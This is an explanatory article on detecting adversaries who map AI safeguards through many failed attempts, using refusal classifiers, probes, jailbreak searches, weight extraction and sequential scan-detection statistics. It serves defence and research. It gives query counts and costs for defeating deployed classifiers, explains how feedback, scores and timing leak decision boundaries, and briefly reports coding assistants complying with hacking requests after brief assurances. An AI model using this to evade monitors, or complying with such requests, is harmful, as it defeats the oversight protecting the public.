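# Detecting adversaries who map AI safeguards through many brief failed attempts

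## What a failed attempt tells an attacker

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to written requests, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer theirs to the public over the internet. A safeguard is any mechanism that stops such a system from giving harmful help, such as help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. An attacker can probe a safeguard by sending the system many requests and learning from the responses where the blocking stops. Each request is an attempt, whether or not it is blocked. A campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes for one purpose, across any number of accounts.

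### The layers of protection

The innermost safeguard is the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same numbers as everything else the model can do.

Developers place refusal classifiers around the model. These are separate models that decide whether to block a request or an answer. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the incoming request and another that saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer as it appears, together with the request that prompted it. In the production version, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a second one that uses more examines only what the first flags. The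 first stage can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal; in one version it sent about 10% of traffic onward. In a trial on live traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05%, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous generation.

A monitor is a separate system that reads requests, answers or a model's internal activity, and flags or blocks misuse. Monitors of internal activity are usually probes, which are small classifiers that take as input activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it handles text. The first stage of the Anthropic system is a probe, and Google has added probes to its production Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The company Reflection AI built a probe for cyber misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and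 colleagues, 2026) compares it with a second language model that reads the plain text. With both set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and the text monitor detected 72.7%.

The Reflection AI probe gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a harm score between 0 and 1, and flags the conversation at the first token whose score passes an alert threshold. Most classifiers work similarly. If *s*(*x*) is the score of input *x* and *τ* is the threshold, the safeguard blocks when *s*(*x*) > *τ*, and the inputs where *s*(*x*) = *τ* form the decision boundary between what the classifier allows and what it blocks. Lowering *τ* catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users. The boundary results from training, and even the developer knows where it lies only from tests, so there may be harmful requests on the allowed side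 that the developer has never seen and that a prober is trying to find.

### What the sender of a blocked request sees

At minimum, a system gives one-bit feedback, meaning the sender learns only whether the attempt was allowed or blocked. Many deployed systems return more. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that when a classifier intervenes, software connected to Claude receives a refusal marker, a policy category such as "cyber", and a short written explanation. When the model itself declines, the reply arrives as ordinary text, so the caller can also tell which layer blocked the attempt.

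Some services return graded assessments of content. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists four risk categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). For each category, the service can report one of four severity levels and whether it filtered the content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes moderation scores that developers can receive alongside generated text. An application's developer receives these details, and its users see only what the developer passes on. This is weak protection if the attacker has a developer account.

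An attacker can also learn from how long a response takes. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks on a user who is potentially violating its policies. If the check passes, the answer begins, and otherwise no text appears. The sender can therefore notice when an answer was delayed. A delay is only weak evidence of an extra check, since networks are slow for many reasons, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that even a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Still, two-stage designs of the kind Anthropic uses are liable to produce such timing differences unless someone deliberately hides them.

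Information theory gives a rough measure of how much each kind of feedback can give away. If the sender expects a block with probability *p*, the answer "allowed" or "blocked" carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

Learning only whether a safeguard refused a request gives an attacker an average of one bit of information if both outcomes were equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if the attacker was already 99% sure of a refusal. An attacker therefore learns almost nothing from a crude request that any safeguard would block. A safeguard that reports one of four levels for each of four categories can return 4⁴ = 256 different reports, or up to eight bits per attempt. The practical difference can be larger than the bit counts suggest, because a score shows how far an input is from the threshold, not just which side it is on.

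In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied several kinds of classifier through their public interfaces. They could still do this when the service returned only labels, without confidence values, but they needed up to 100 times more queries.

Written explanations are harder to judge, because honest users need them. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as a payment system, with a guardrail that approves or rejects each action. The attacker read every rejection message and adapted to it. It succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios when every rejection used one fixed message, and in 39.3% when rejections came with explanations written under hand-made rules of caution. The explanations raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack by only 1.5 percentage points. On a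 second benchmark, where no attacker read the messages, the same change raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%, which suggests that most of the increase in the first test came from the attacker reading the explanations.

Training can reduce the added risk of explaining, however. After the guardrail was trained over repeated rounds against such an attacker, on both what to block and what to say, attack success fell back to 31.1%, and the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks was 9.8 points higher than under the fixed message. The comparison rests on a single training run with one agent and one guardrail model, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

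### Three things an attacker may be after

A prober may want to find the decision boundary of a monitor or refusal classifier. Blocked attempts are very useful for this because each one identifies an input on the blocked side of the boundary.

The attacker may instead be probing the model's own refusals. These are less consistent than a classifier's verdicts, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and may decline a request once and answer it the next time. The two targets can be difficult to tell apart from outside. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a protected system's refusals come from both the guardrail and the model's own training. In one of their settings, the guardrail accounted for 41–45% of the refusals and the model for the rest. The operator can count the two exactly, since a guardrail's block replaces the model's answer with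 a fixed text. Anyone building a detector should record which layer refused each request, because a run of refusals by the model is evidence of a different search from a run of blocks by a classifier.

The third possible target is the weights. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or copying its behaviour, by querying it. Attackers often copy behaviour through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports campaigns by three companies that drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An extractor collects answers, so most of its attempts succeed, and a detector that counts only refusals will miss it.

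Extraction can also help an attacker find a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues observe that a copy of a model that detects abuse, such as a spam filter, can help an attacker avoid detection by the original. Work on a private copy leaves no trace in the provider's log, so the queries used to make the copy may be the only ones the defender can catch.

### Judging one request or many

Let *x*ₜ be the *t*-th request to reach a system, including any conversation that came before it, and let *a*ₜ be the decision to allow or block. A per-request defence has the form

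*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ).

However sophisticated *f* may be, it treats a request in the same way whether it is the first of its kind or the ten-thousandth (apart from any randomness built into *f*). An aggregate-level defence keeps a stored state *S* and has two parts:

*a*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁)

*S*ₜ = *u*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The function *g* makes a decision based on the current request and the state, and *u* then updates the state. The state may be as small as one counter per account or as large as an archive of every request. The decision can also affect more than the current request, for example by suspending an account.

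Papers call the two kinds of defence stateless and stateful. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) drew the contrast for image classifiers and argued that using the history of queries to detect the search for a deceptive image was more promising than judging each image alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for language models. Alfano and colleagues, however, apply "stateful" to a probe that remembers earlier parts of the same conversation. That probe carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so here it counts as a per-request defence.

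Commercial services already combine aggregate-level rules with blocks on individual requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds set thresholds. For customers under an agreement that OpenAI retains none of their data, it adds blocks on individual requests. The thresholds apply to those customers as well, so OpenAI must still be keeping some form of tally for them.

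A state is useful only if the defender knows which requests belong together. Linkage is evidence that several accounts or requests belong to the same actor, such as a shared payment card or matching times of activity. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers reach one person. A linked group may include several unrelated people who share an office connection, and one person may control many groups that the service cannot connect.

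### Nine refusals from three accounts

Suppose a publisher runs an assistant that must not reveal the ending of *Harbour*, an unreleased novel. The assistant's refusal classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.50. The following lines, invented for this example, are from one morning's log of blocked requests.

| Time | Account | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
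| 09:02 | A | How does the novel *Harbour* end? | 0.97 |
| 09:05 | B | How does the novel *Harbour* end, in one line? | 0.95 |
| 09:11 | C | Who is alive at the end of the novel *Harbour*? | 0.91 |
| 09:14 | A | Who is alive in the last chapter of *Harbour*? | 0.88 |
| 09:20 | B | Who speaks in the last chapter of *Harbour*? | 0.79 |
| 09:23 | C | Who speaks last in *Harbour*? | 0.74 |
| 09:31 | A | Which character speaks last in *Harbour*? | 0.66 |
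| 09:34 | B | Which character has the last line in *Harbour*? | 0.58 |
| 09:40 | C | Which character has the last line? | 0.53 |

No single log entry warrants investigation. In each one, a reader asked about the ending and the classifier correctly blocked the question. Sorting the log by account adds little, because an eager fan might also get three refusals in forty minutes.

Read together, the lines show the score falling at every step and finishing 0.03 above the threshold. The accounts also reuse one another's wording. At 09:14 account A uses the phrase "who is alive", which only C had used before, and at 09:20 B repeats "the last chapter" from A. Three strangers would be unlikely to reuse one another's phrases like this. The log justifies asking who owns the accounts, but it does not prove bad intent, since three employees testing the assistant before its launch could leave the same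 trace.

Only the publisher can see the score column. With one-bit feedback, the sender has seen nine identical refusals and cannot tell that the last question came close. If the assistant had returned its scores, the sender would see the same downward trend as the defender.

A prompt that is harmless on its own can be part of a large campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, variations of which arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

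### Error rates and the unit they count

Two numbers describe how well a detector works:

false-positive rate = benign units flagged ÷ all benign units

detection rate = attacks caught ÷ all attacks.

Papers also call the detection rate recall or power. Neither rate means much unless the reader knows what was counted. Chen and colleagues set their image detector to flag 0.1% of benign queries. If errors were independent, a user who sent 1,000 benign queries would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so a rate that seems low per query could be too high per user. How useful any given rate is also depends on how rare attackers are.

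*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts a campaign as caught once the system denies any one of its harmful requests, even if earlier ones went through. The paper therefore also reports how many turns the attacker had before the first denial. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that received a refusal.

An aggregate-level detector can monitor one of three units, and the morning at the publisher shows how much the choice matters. The simplest unit is one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and responses and blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. A rule of this type that reacted to five refusals a day would never have fired on A, B or C.

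A detector can instead group similar requests regardless of who sent them. The 2026 monitor of agent traffic clusters conversations from all accounts by content, and it would probably put all nine questions about *Harbour* in one cluster.

The widest unit is the whole population of users over a period of time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tests whether a week's traffic contains accounts that are unusual as a group, even though each sends no more than a typical user. Khilar counts false alarms in weeks and aims to flag at most 1% of the weeks that contain no campaign. Ordinary users also form groups, as when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, so the test can detect a campaign only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group. The test would miss nine questions about a novel,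 but it might be the only way to detect a campaign spread over thousands of accounts.

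## How much many attempts can reveal

In the invented publisher's log, nine attempts brought a classifier's score from 0.97 down to 0.53. Published searches against real systems have taken from a few requests to more than a hundred billion, mostly because attackers want different things. Getting a single answer from a model that refuses inconsistently takes few requests, while recovering the weights of even a tiny network from labels alone takes an extremely large number.

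### Getting past a classifier

An attacker does not have to map a whole decision boundary to get past it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built a theory of query search on this observation, with spam filters as their main example. Their attacker knows one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can ask for a verdict on any other. The attacker also has an ideal message *x*ᵃ, such as the most persuasive sales pitch, and every departure from it has a price. Sending *x* instead costs

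*a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the value of the *i*-th feature (whether a certain word appears, for example) and *a*ᵢ is the price of changing it. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter allows.

Lowd and Meek proved that this takes few queries if the filter is a linear classifier, which blocks a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, the attacker can get a message past the filter with changes at most 1 + *ε* times as large as the smallest that would work, and the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The queries needed per feature grow only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratios between the weights. For 1,000 features and a precision of 1%, that suggests on the order of 10,000 queries.

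The problem is harder when features are either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The attacker can still find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again in polynomially many queries, even if much of the boundary remains unknown.

The guarantee does not hold for arbitrary rules. If a filter allows exactly two messages and the attacker knows only the worse one, the attacker can find the other only through a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

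These theorems don't cover modern refusal classifiers, which are large nonlinear networks. A sender controls the text of a request but cannot set the numerical features that the network derives from it, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports that an automated search with one-bit feedback succeeded against two leading systems. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. People had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and achieved one full success.

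AISI used a rubric to grade the resulting answers on whether they contained specific technical details. On harmful questions that the search had not used, the average score against Anthropic's system rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting strategies. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average was 75.6%. These are average grades, so 25.5% does not mean one attempt in four succeeded. The search dealt only with the classifiers. The researchers got past the models' own refusals separately, which AISI describes as much easier.

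Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, so money would stop almost nobody. Expertise was a larger obstacle, since AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the search also raised many flags, and they recommend adding an aggregate-level defence. The accounts they used were exempt from bans, and AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account.

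The exemption matters for anyone designing a detector, because a single account that sent 660,000 queries over 30 days would average 22,000 a day, which even a crude volume limit would catch. AISI therefore measured what a classifier reveals when nobody acts on its flags. The experiment did not test how far the same search would get against a defence that groups related requests. It does show that a classifier's record against human testers doesn't prove it can withstand a sustained automated search.

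### Asking again after a refusal

Because a model's refusals are partly random, an attacker can simply ask again. Let *r* be the chance that one attempt gets through and *R* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*.

The term (1 − *r*)^*R* is the chance that every attempt fails. At *r* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 500. A model that refuses 99% of the time is therefore weak protection against someone willing to repeat the question hundreds of times.

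| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

Privacy researchers use the same quantity. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, measures the chance that a language model outputs a given passage from its training data at least once in *n* attempts.

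If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *r*, an attacker needs about 3/*r* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or 299 when *r* is 1%. The average number of refusals before the first success is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 99 at *r* = 1% and 999 at *r* = 0.1%. Better refusals therefore slow the attacker down and give an aggregate-level defence more failed attempts to detect, though the second benefit is lost if nobody examines those attempts.

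The formula can be wrong in either direction because real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict on the same input, so repeating a blocked request word for word achieves nothing. Refusals within one conversation are also linked, because the model's earlier refusal is part of its input when it answers again.

When *r* differs between requests, applying the formula to the average *r* always overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose that half of all harmful requests get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average *r* is 1%, but for a randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 43% after 100 attempts and 50% after 500. A tester who wants to know what retries can achieve should therefore repeat each request many times and report the results per request.

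In the AISI results, taking the best of 50 answers to each question instead of the average raised the score from 25.5% to 39.9% for Anthropic's system and from 75.6% to 94.3% for OpenAI's. The increase for Anthropic's system was modest for so many attempts. These scores are rubric grades, so they cannot be used as values of *r* in the formula.

The formula is too optimistic for the defender when the attacker learns from each failure, because *r* then rises during the campaign. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how much this learning is worth. They propose that an attacker who will accept a failure probability of *ε* needs at least

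*N* = log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

queries, where *I* is the mutual information between the response and the fact the attacker wants to learn, in other words the average number of bits that one response reveals about it.

The formula is wrong as a strict lower bound. If the attacker wants a yes-or-no fact and every response reveals it without error, then *I* = 1 and one query is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven for a failure probability of 1%. It is better understood as a scaling rule for noisy feedback, and the experiments support that reading. Across seven language models, attacks that adapted to the responses needed about 1,000 queries when only the answer text was visible, about 100 when logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) were also visible, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible.

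Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the logarithm of *N* against the logarithm of *I*. The rule predicts a slope of −1, and the slopes for the adaptive attacks lay between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only rephrased the request needed far more queries and had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information helped them little. The tested models, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and the query counts will not apply to current systems. The inverse relation is more likely to last, and it implies that a provider who doubles the useful information in each response roughly halves the length of the campaign a detector has to catch.

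### What real attackers have needed

Records of actual misuse suggest that many attackers never reach hundreds of attempts. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of prompt logs from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that the attackers used no sophisticated techniques and that a brief, unverified assurance usually made the model comply. In terms of the formula, *r* was often so high that *R* hardly mattered.

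Some models did refuse, but two cases show the limits of a detector that relies on a run of refusals. In the first, a model repeatedly refused to continue work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had delivered a basic version, so the harm came before the refusals. In the second, an attacker argued for a long time with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. The first model's record of the attacker's activity ended with the switch. In a third case, a set of automated intrusion campaigns that lasted several months, Cisco Talos found little or no sign of refusals.

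The sample is biased towards people careless enough to leave their logs in public, and Talos gives no refusal rates to estimate *r* from. The logs also concern hacking, where a strict safeguard would also block legitimate security testers, who make many of the same requests. They are weak evidence about the classifiers that AISI attacked, which the developers built to stop a narrower class of biological misuse. A long search mainly threatens strong safeguards, and a provider with weak safeguards will see few long searches because attackers don't need them.

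### Recovering the weights

Someone who obtained a model's weights could run the model without the provider's classifiers, monitors or logs, but one-bit answers limit how much an attacker can learn about the weights. The 800,000 answers in the campaign against GPT-5's classifier carry at most 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, which is small for a language model, holds 16 billion bits. Even with perfectly chosen queries, an attacker who knew nothing about the weights in advance would need 20,000 times as many answers to recover them.

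This argument is stronger for large models than for small safeguards. A probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits holds 65,536 bits, so counting bits does not rule out recovering it from 800,000 answers. Recovering it is still difficult in practice because the sender cannot set the activations that the probe reads. The argument is also weaker if an attacker already knows most of a model's weights, as may happen when a developer has made small changes to a public model.

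Full text answers weaken the argument further. An answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 8,300 bits, so two million answers could carry over 16 billion. Real text carries far fewer because it is predictable. The attacker would also need both enough bits and a way to compute the weights from them.

Published attacks have recovered weights mainly when the models gave detailed outputs or were very small. Tramèr and colleagues copied simple classifiers hosted by Amazon and BigML using at most a few thousand queries. The services returned confidence scores, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves to stand in for a customer's.

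In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models. Using an interface that reported token probabilities, they obtained the final layer of OpenAI's ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12. They recovered each layer only up to a linear transformation, meaning they had the true weights multiplied by an unknown matrix. For one version of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the network's width, for $200, and estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost about $2,000.

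The attack stopped at that layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to a second one because the rest of the network is nonlinear. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the work, so the prices no longer apply.

In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that hiding the probabilities is not a complete remedy. They recovered the output layer of a small language model, a table of 512 by 64 numbers, from an interface that returned only the chosen token but let users make particular tokens more or less likely. This was again a single layer, recovered up to a transformation, and the researchers ran the model themselves.

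Cryptographers have gone further with small image classifiers that return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", by treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. In 2025, researchers presented a method and argued that the effort it requires grows polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) later found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this does not always hold. Some neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) are active for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Ito and colleagues also proposed a way to recover such neurons indirectly, which yields a network that behaves like the original in nearly all cases.

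A year later, the same three researchers reported the first complete label-only recovery of trained deep networks. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, or roughly 14,000 weights.

| Work | Target | What the sender saw | What the attack recovered | Queries |
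|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Simple hosted classifiers | Labels with confidence scores | The whole model | 650 to 4,013 |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI's ada | Token probabilities | One layer | Under 20 million |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI's babbage | Token probabilities | One layer | Under 40 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Image classifier, four hidden layers | Labels only | Nearly the whole model | About 5 billion |
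| Ito and colleagues | Image classifier, six hidden layers | Labels only | Nearly the whole model | About 106 billion |

The smaller of the two label-only recoveries took roughly 390,000 queries per weight, more than ten thousand times what the bit count alone would require. The larger network had two more layers and only about 4% more weights, but recovering it took 20 times as many queries. The researchers chose how much data to collect, so neither query count is a minimum. They also assumed that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any numerical input with high precision, which someone sending text to a language model cannot do.

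*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster way to process the collected answers and reports speed-ups of several orders of magnitude on small networks. This saves the attacker computing time, which a provider never sees. The attacker's main burden is still the queries, which the provider can see. On present evidence, recovery of a large language model's full weights through one-bit feedback is therefore a remote threat, and detecting it is less urgent than detecting other attacks.

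### Copying behaviour without the weights

An attacker may not need the original weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between model theft that aims for fidelity, where the copy must respond like the original to every input, and theft that aims for accuracy, where the copy only has to match the original's performance in some area, such as writing code. Distillation usually aims for accuracy. The attacker begins with a model that already handles language well, so the original's answers do not have to supply all the information in its weights.

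A copy's measured accuracy depends on the inputs used to test it. Ito and colleagues found that their recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, but those inputs were random noise rather than pictures. The choice of inputs matters more for a copied refusal classifier, because most ordinary requests are far from the threshold. A copy could agree with the original on 99% of them and still be wrong about the few borderline requests the attacker wanted it for.

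Such errors matter less in a copied language model, because buyers and users care about ordinary tasks. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed used about as many requests as Carlini and colleagues allowed for extracting a single layer of ada. That layer had no immediate practical use, but 16 million answers from a leading model are enough to train a competitor.

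## Counting failures from one source

Network administrators had to detect many brief failed connection attempts long before language models existed. A computer on the internet has a numerical address, and each program that accepts connections does so at a numbered port. If an attacker wants to break into an organisation's network but does not know which machines run vulnerable software, they can try one address after another and note which ones respond. Security researchers call this scanning. Many addresses have no machine behind them, so most of a scanner's attempts fail. Someone probing an AI safeguard also produces failures because they do not know in advance which attempts will get through.

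### Fixed windows and thresholds

The earliest scan detectors counted how many addresses a source contacted within a set time. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) reviews several. The Network Security Monitor, from 1990, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within its time window. Snort, a later system, had a default limit of five addresses in 60 seconds. Bro counted only failed connections for common services such as the web and email, and flagged a source once the count of distinct addresses reached 100. The two laboratories that supplied data for the paper had lowered this to 20.

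A patient scanner can stay under any such limit, and a busy innocent machine may exceed it every day. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) point out that a short time window makes a detector overreact to harmless bursts, while a long one makes it slow. They examined ten-minute samples of one laboratory's internal traffic and found nine entries, none of them attackers, that had contacted new machines faster than once every ten seconds. Four were the laboratory's own vulnerability scanner under different aliases, three were mail servers, and two were programs that index web pages. The threshold missed another appearance of the vulnerability scanner, which had contacted only 51 addresses that time.

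### The Threshold Random Walk

The 2004 paper replaced the fixed count with a test that weighs successes against failures. Its data came from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), where about 4% of 131,836 addresses were in use, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), where 42% of 512 were. The share of failures separated scanners from ordinary visitors, but the number of failures did not, partly because scanners work at very different speeds. Nearly all visitors that the two sites had not already identified as hostile had failed at either none or all of the addresses they tried.

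Jung and colleagues turned this pattern into a choice between two hypotheses about each source:

*H*₀: the source is benign, and each attempt succeeds with probability *θ*₀.

*H*₁: the source is a scanner, and each attempt succeeds with the lower probability *θ*₁.

Only the first attempt at each address counts, so a user who keeps retrying one broken server adds a single failure. If *Y*ᵢ is the outcome at the *i*-th new address, the likelihood ratio after *n* addresses is

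Λₙ = ∏ᵢ P(*Y*ᵢ | *H*₁) / P(*Y*ᵢ | *H*₀).

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the scanner hypothesis explains a source's record than the benign hypothesis does. Let *θ*₁ be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the source is a scanner, and *θ*₀ the probability if it is benign. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by *θ*₁/*θ*₀, which is below 1, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀), which is above 1.

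The operator then chooses a desired detection rate *β* and a tolerable false-positive rate *α*, here the share of benign sources wrongly flagged. These fix two thresholds:

upper threshold = *β* / *α*

lower threshold = (1 − *β*) / (1 − *α*).

The detector raises an alarm when Λ reaches the upper threshold and clears the source when Λ falls to the lower one. In between, it waits for another attempt.

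The thresholds come from the statistician Abraham Wald. Every record that ends in an alarm is at least *β*/*α* times as probable for a scanner as for a benign source. The actual detection and false-positive rates are the sums of these probabilities over all such records, so the detection rate is at least *β*/*α* times the false-positive rate. A detection rate cannot exceed 1, so the actual false-positive rate is at most *α*/*β*. For *α* = 1% and *β* = 99%, the limit is 1.01%.

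With those values, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower one is 1/99. Suppose benign attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's succeed 20% of the time. Each failure then multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. Four straight failures give 4, 16, 64 and 256, which raises the alarm. If a success follows the second failure, Λ goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the alarm comes at the sixth attempt. At these settings, the test flags a source when its failures exceed its successes by four and clears it when its successes exceed its failures by four. The test is called Threshold Random Walk (TRW) because the logarithm of Λ moves up or down one step with each attempt.

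Wald's theory also predicts how long a scanner will last. The average number of attempts before a verdict is approximately

E[*N* | *H*₁] = [*β* ln(*β*/*α*) + (1 − *β*) ln((1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*))] / [*θ*₁ ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) + (1 − *θ*₁) ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀))].

The formula divides the evidence the test requires by the average evidence from one attempt. It gives 5.4 attempts for the example and 11.8 if scans succeed 40% of the time, so the test takes longer when an attacker guesses better.

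On a day of LBL traffic, with these settings, TRW was faster than the two older detectors and caught far more scanners:

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Scanners caught | Average addresses contacted before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRW | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |

At ICSI, TRW caught 99.2% of scanners, again after about four attempts, with no false alarms. Jung and colleagues conclude that four or five attempts are enough.

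The detection rates need some caution because nobody knew which unidentified visitors were scanners. The researchers labelled as suspects those that failed at more than 80% of the addresses they tried, then tested a detector that also looks for failures. They call their own argument "nearly circular". The speed comparison is more reliable. TRW flagged every scanner that Bro had found, and did so after about four addresses instead of more than 20.

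TRW wrongly flagged 33 of LBL's 2,811 benign sources, or 1.2%, counting only sources that had tried at least four addresses. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. A proxy is a machine that passes on traffic for many people through one address.

The same mathematics can replace the fixed window where speed is the warning sign. If benign machines contact new addresses at a rate *λ*₀ during a burst and an infected machine does so at a higher rate *λ*₁, the test of Jung, Milito and Paxson raises an alarm at the *n*-th new contact when the elapsed time is at most

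*T*ₙ = [*n* ln(*λ*₁/*λ*₀) − ln(*β*/*α*)] / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₀).

With rates of 3 and 20 per second, *α* = 0.001% and *β* = 99%, the detector cannot raise an alarm before the seventh contact, and 20 contacts trigger one only if they fall within about 1.6 seconds. The permitted time grows with the number of contacts, so the detector doesn't need a window fixed in advance.

### A security tester under the same rule

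An operator could apply TRW to an AI service by treating each request as an attempt and each block as a failure. Suppose a company employs a security tester to find holes in its own software, and the safeguard blocks half the tester's requests. At the settings above, blocks are as likely as answers to get four ahead first, so the chance of an alarm is 50%.

For a user with a block rate *q*, if blocks are independent, the chance of an alarm is

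*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)⁴).

| Share of requests blocked | Chance of an alarm | Average requests before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 40% | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.0 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 6.6 |

Lowering the target false-alarm rate, *α*, helps the tester only a little. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises the upper threshold to 9,900, which is seven steps away, and leaves the lower threshold four steps away. The tester's chance of an alarm falls only from 50% to 4/11, or 36%. Wald's guarantee does not apply to the tester, because it covers only users who fit the benign model.

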